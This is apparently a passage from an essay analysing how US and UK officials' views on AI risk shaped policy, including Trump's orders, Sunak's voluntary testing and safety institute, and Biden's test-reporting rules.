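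Officials' concern was not enough to change policy. Trump dropped the May draft although Bessent, Wiles and Sean Cairncross wanted it, and the government did not adopt Kevin Hassett's idea of approving AI models the way it approves drugs. Sacks came to take misuse seriously but still opposed the remedy.

The order's revival suggests that the worried officials nevertheless made a difference. Trump could easily have left the draft shelved. Without the three who revived it, the order would probably have come later or not at all, though company executives were also pressing for a decision.

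Trump's autumn measures show that a government can start working on a risk its president doesn't believe in. Congress was preparing bills, an election was coming, and the companies were willing to sign. But people around him, above all Bessent, had become worried by then, so the measures don't show that policy would have moved if everyone in the administration had shared the president's view. The measures also placed no binding duty on developers, which a president who took the risk seriously might have asked for.

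Sunak makes that last point less certain, because he took the risk seriously but chose voluntary testing. He went furthest in public, speaking of extinction, while Burnham spoke of loss of control, and Biden and Lutnick mainly of misuse. The order is nearly reversed when they are ranked by how forcefully they acted on AI companies. Lutnick's letter led Anthropic to take a product offline, and Biden made developers report their tests, while Sunak required nothing and Burnham had passed no law by early December 2026. How forcefully an official acts more likely depends on the legal powers he already has and how he feels about regulation. Biden and Lutnick could use existing statutes on defence production and exports, while Sunak would have had to ask Parliament for a new one and didn't want to. These cases are too few to show that fear of extinction makes politicians timid.

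Sunak's change of mind probably had its greatest effect on how Britain spent its AI money. His government had promised £100 million for an AI taskforce before he met the company heads, and the taskforce became a safety institute only afterwards. A prime minister who cared only about growth might well have spent the same money on computing power for British companies.

Policy also influenced officials' beliefs, as with the AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham. In America, when Mythos appeared, officials could send the next models to the testing centre that Trump had left in place. Both institutions still existed when other officials became worried, partly because neither depended on its government continuing to believe in existential risk.
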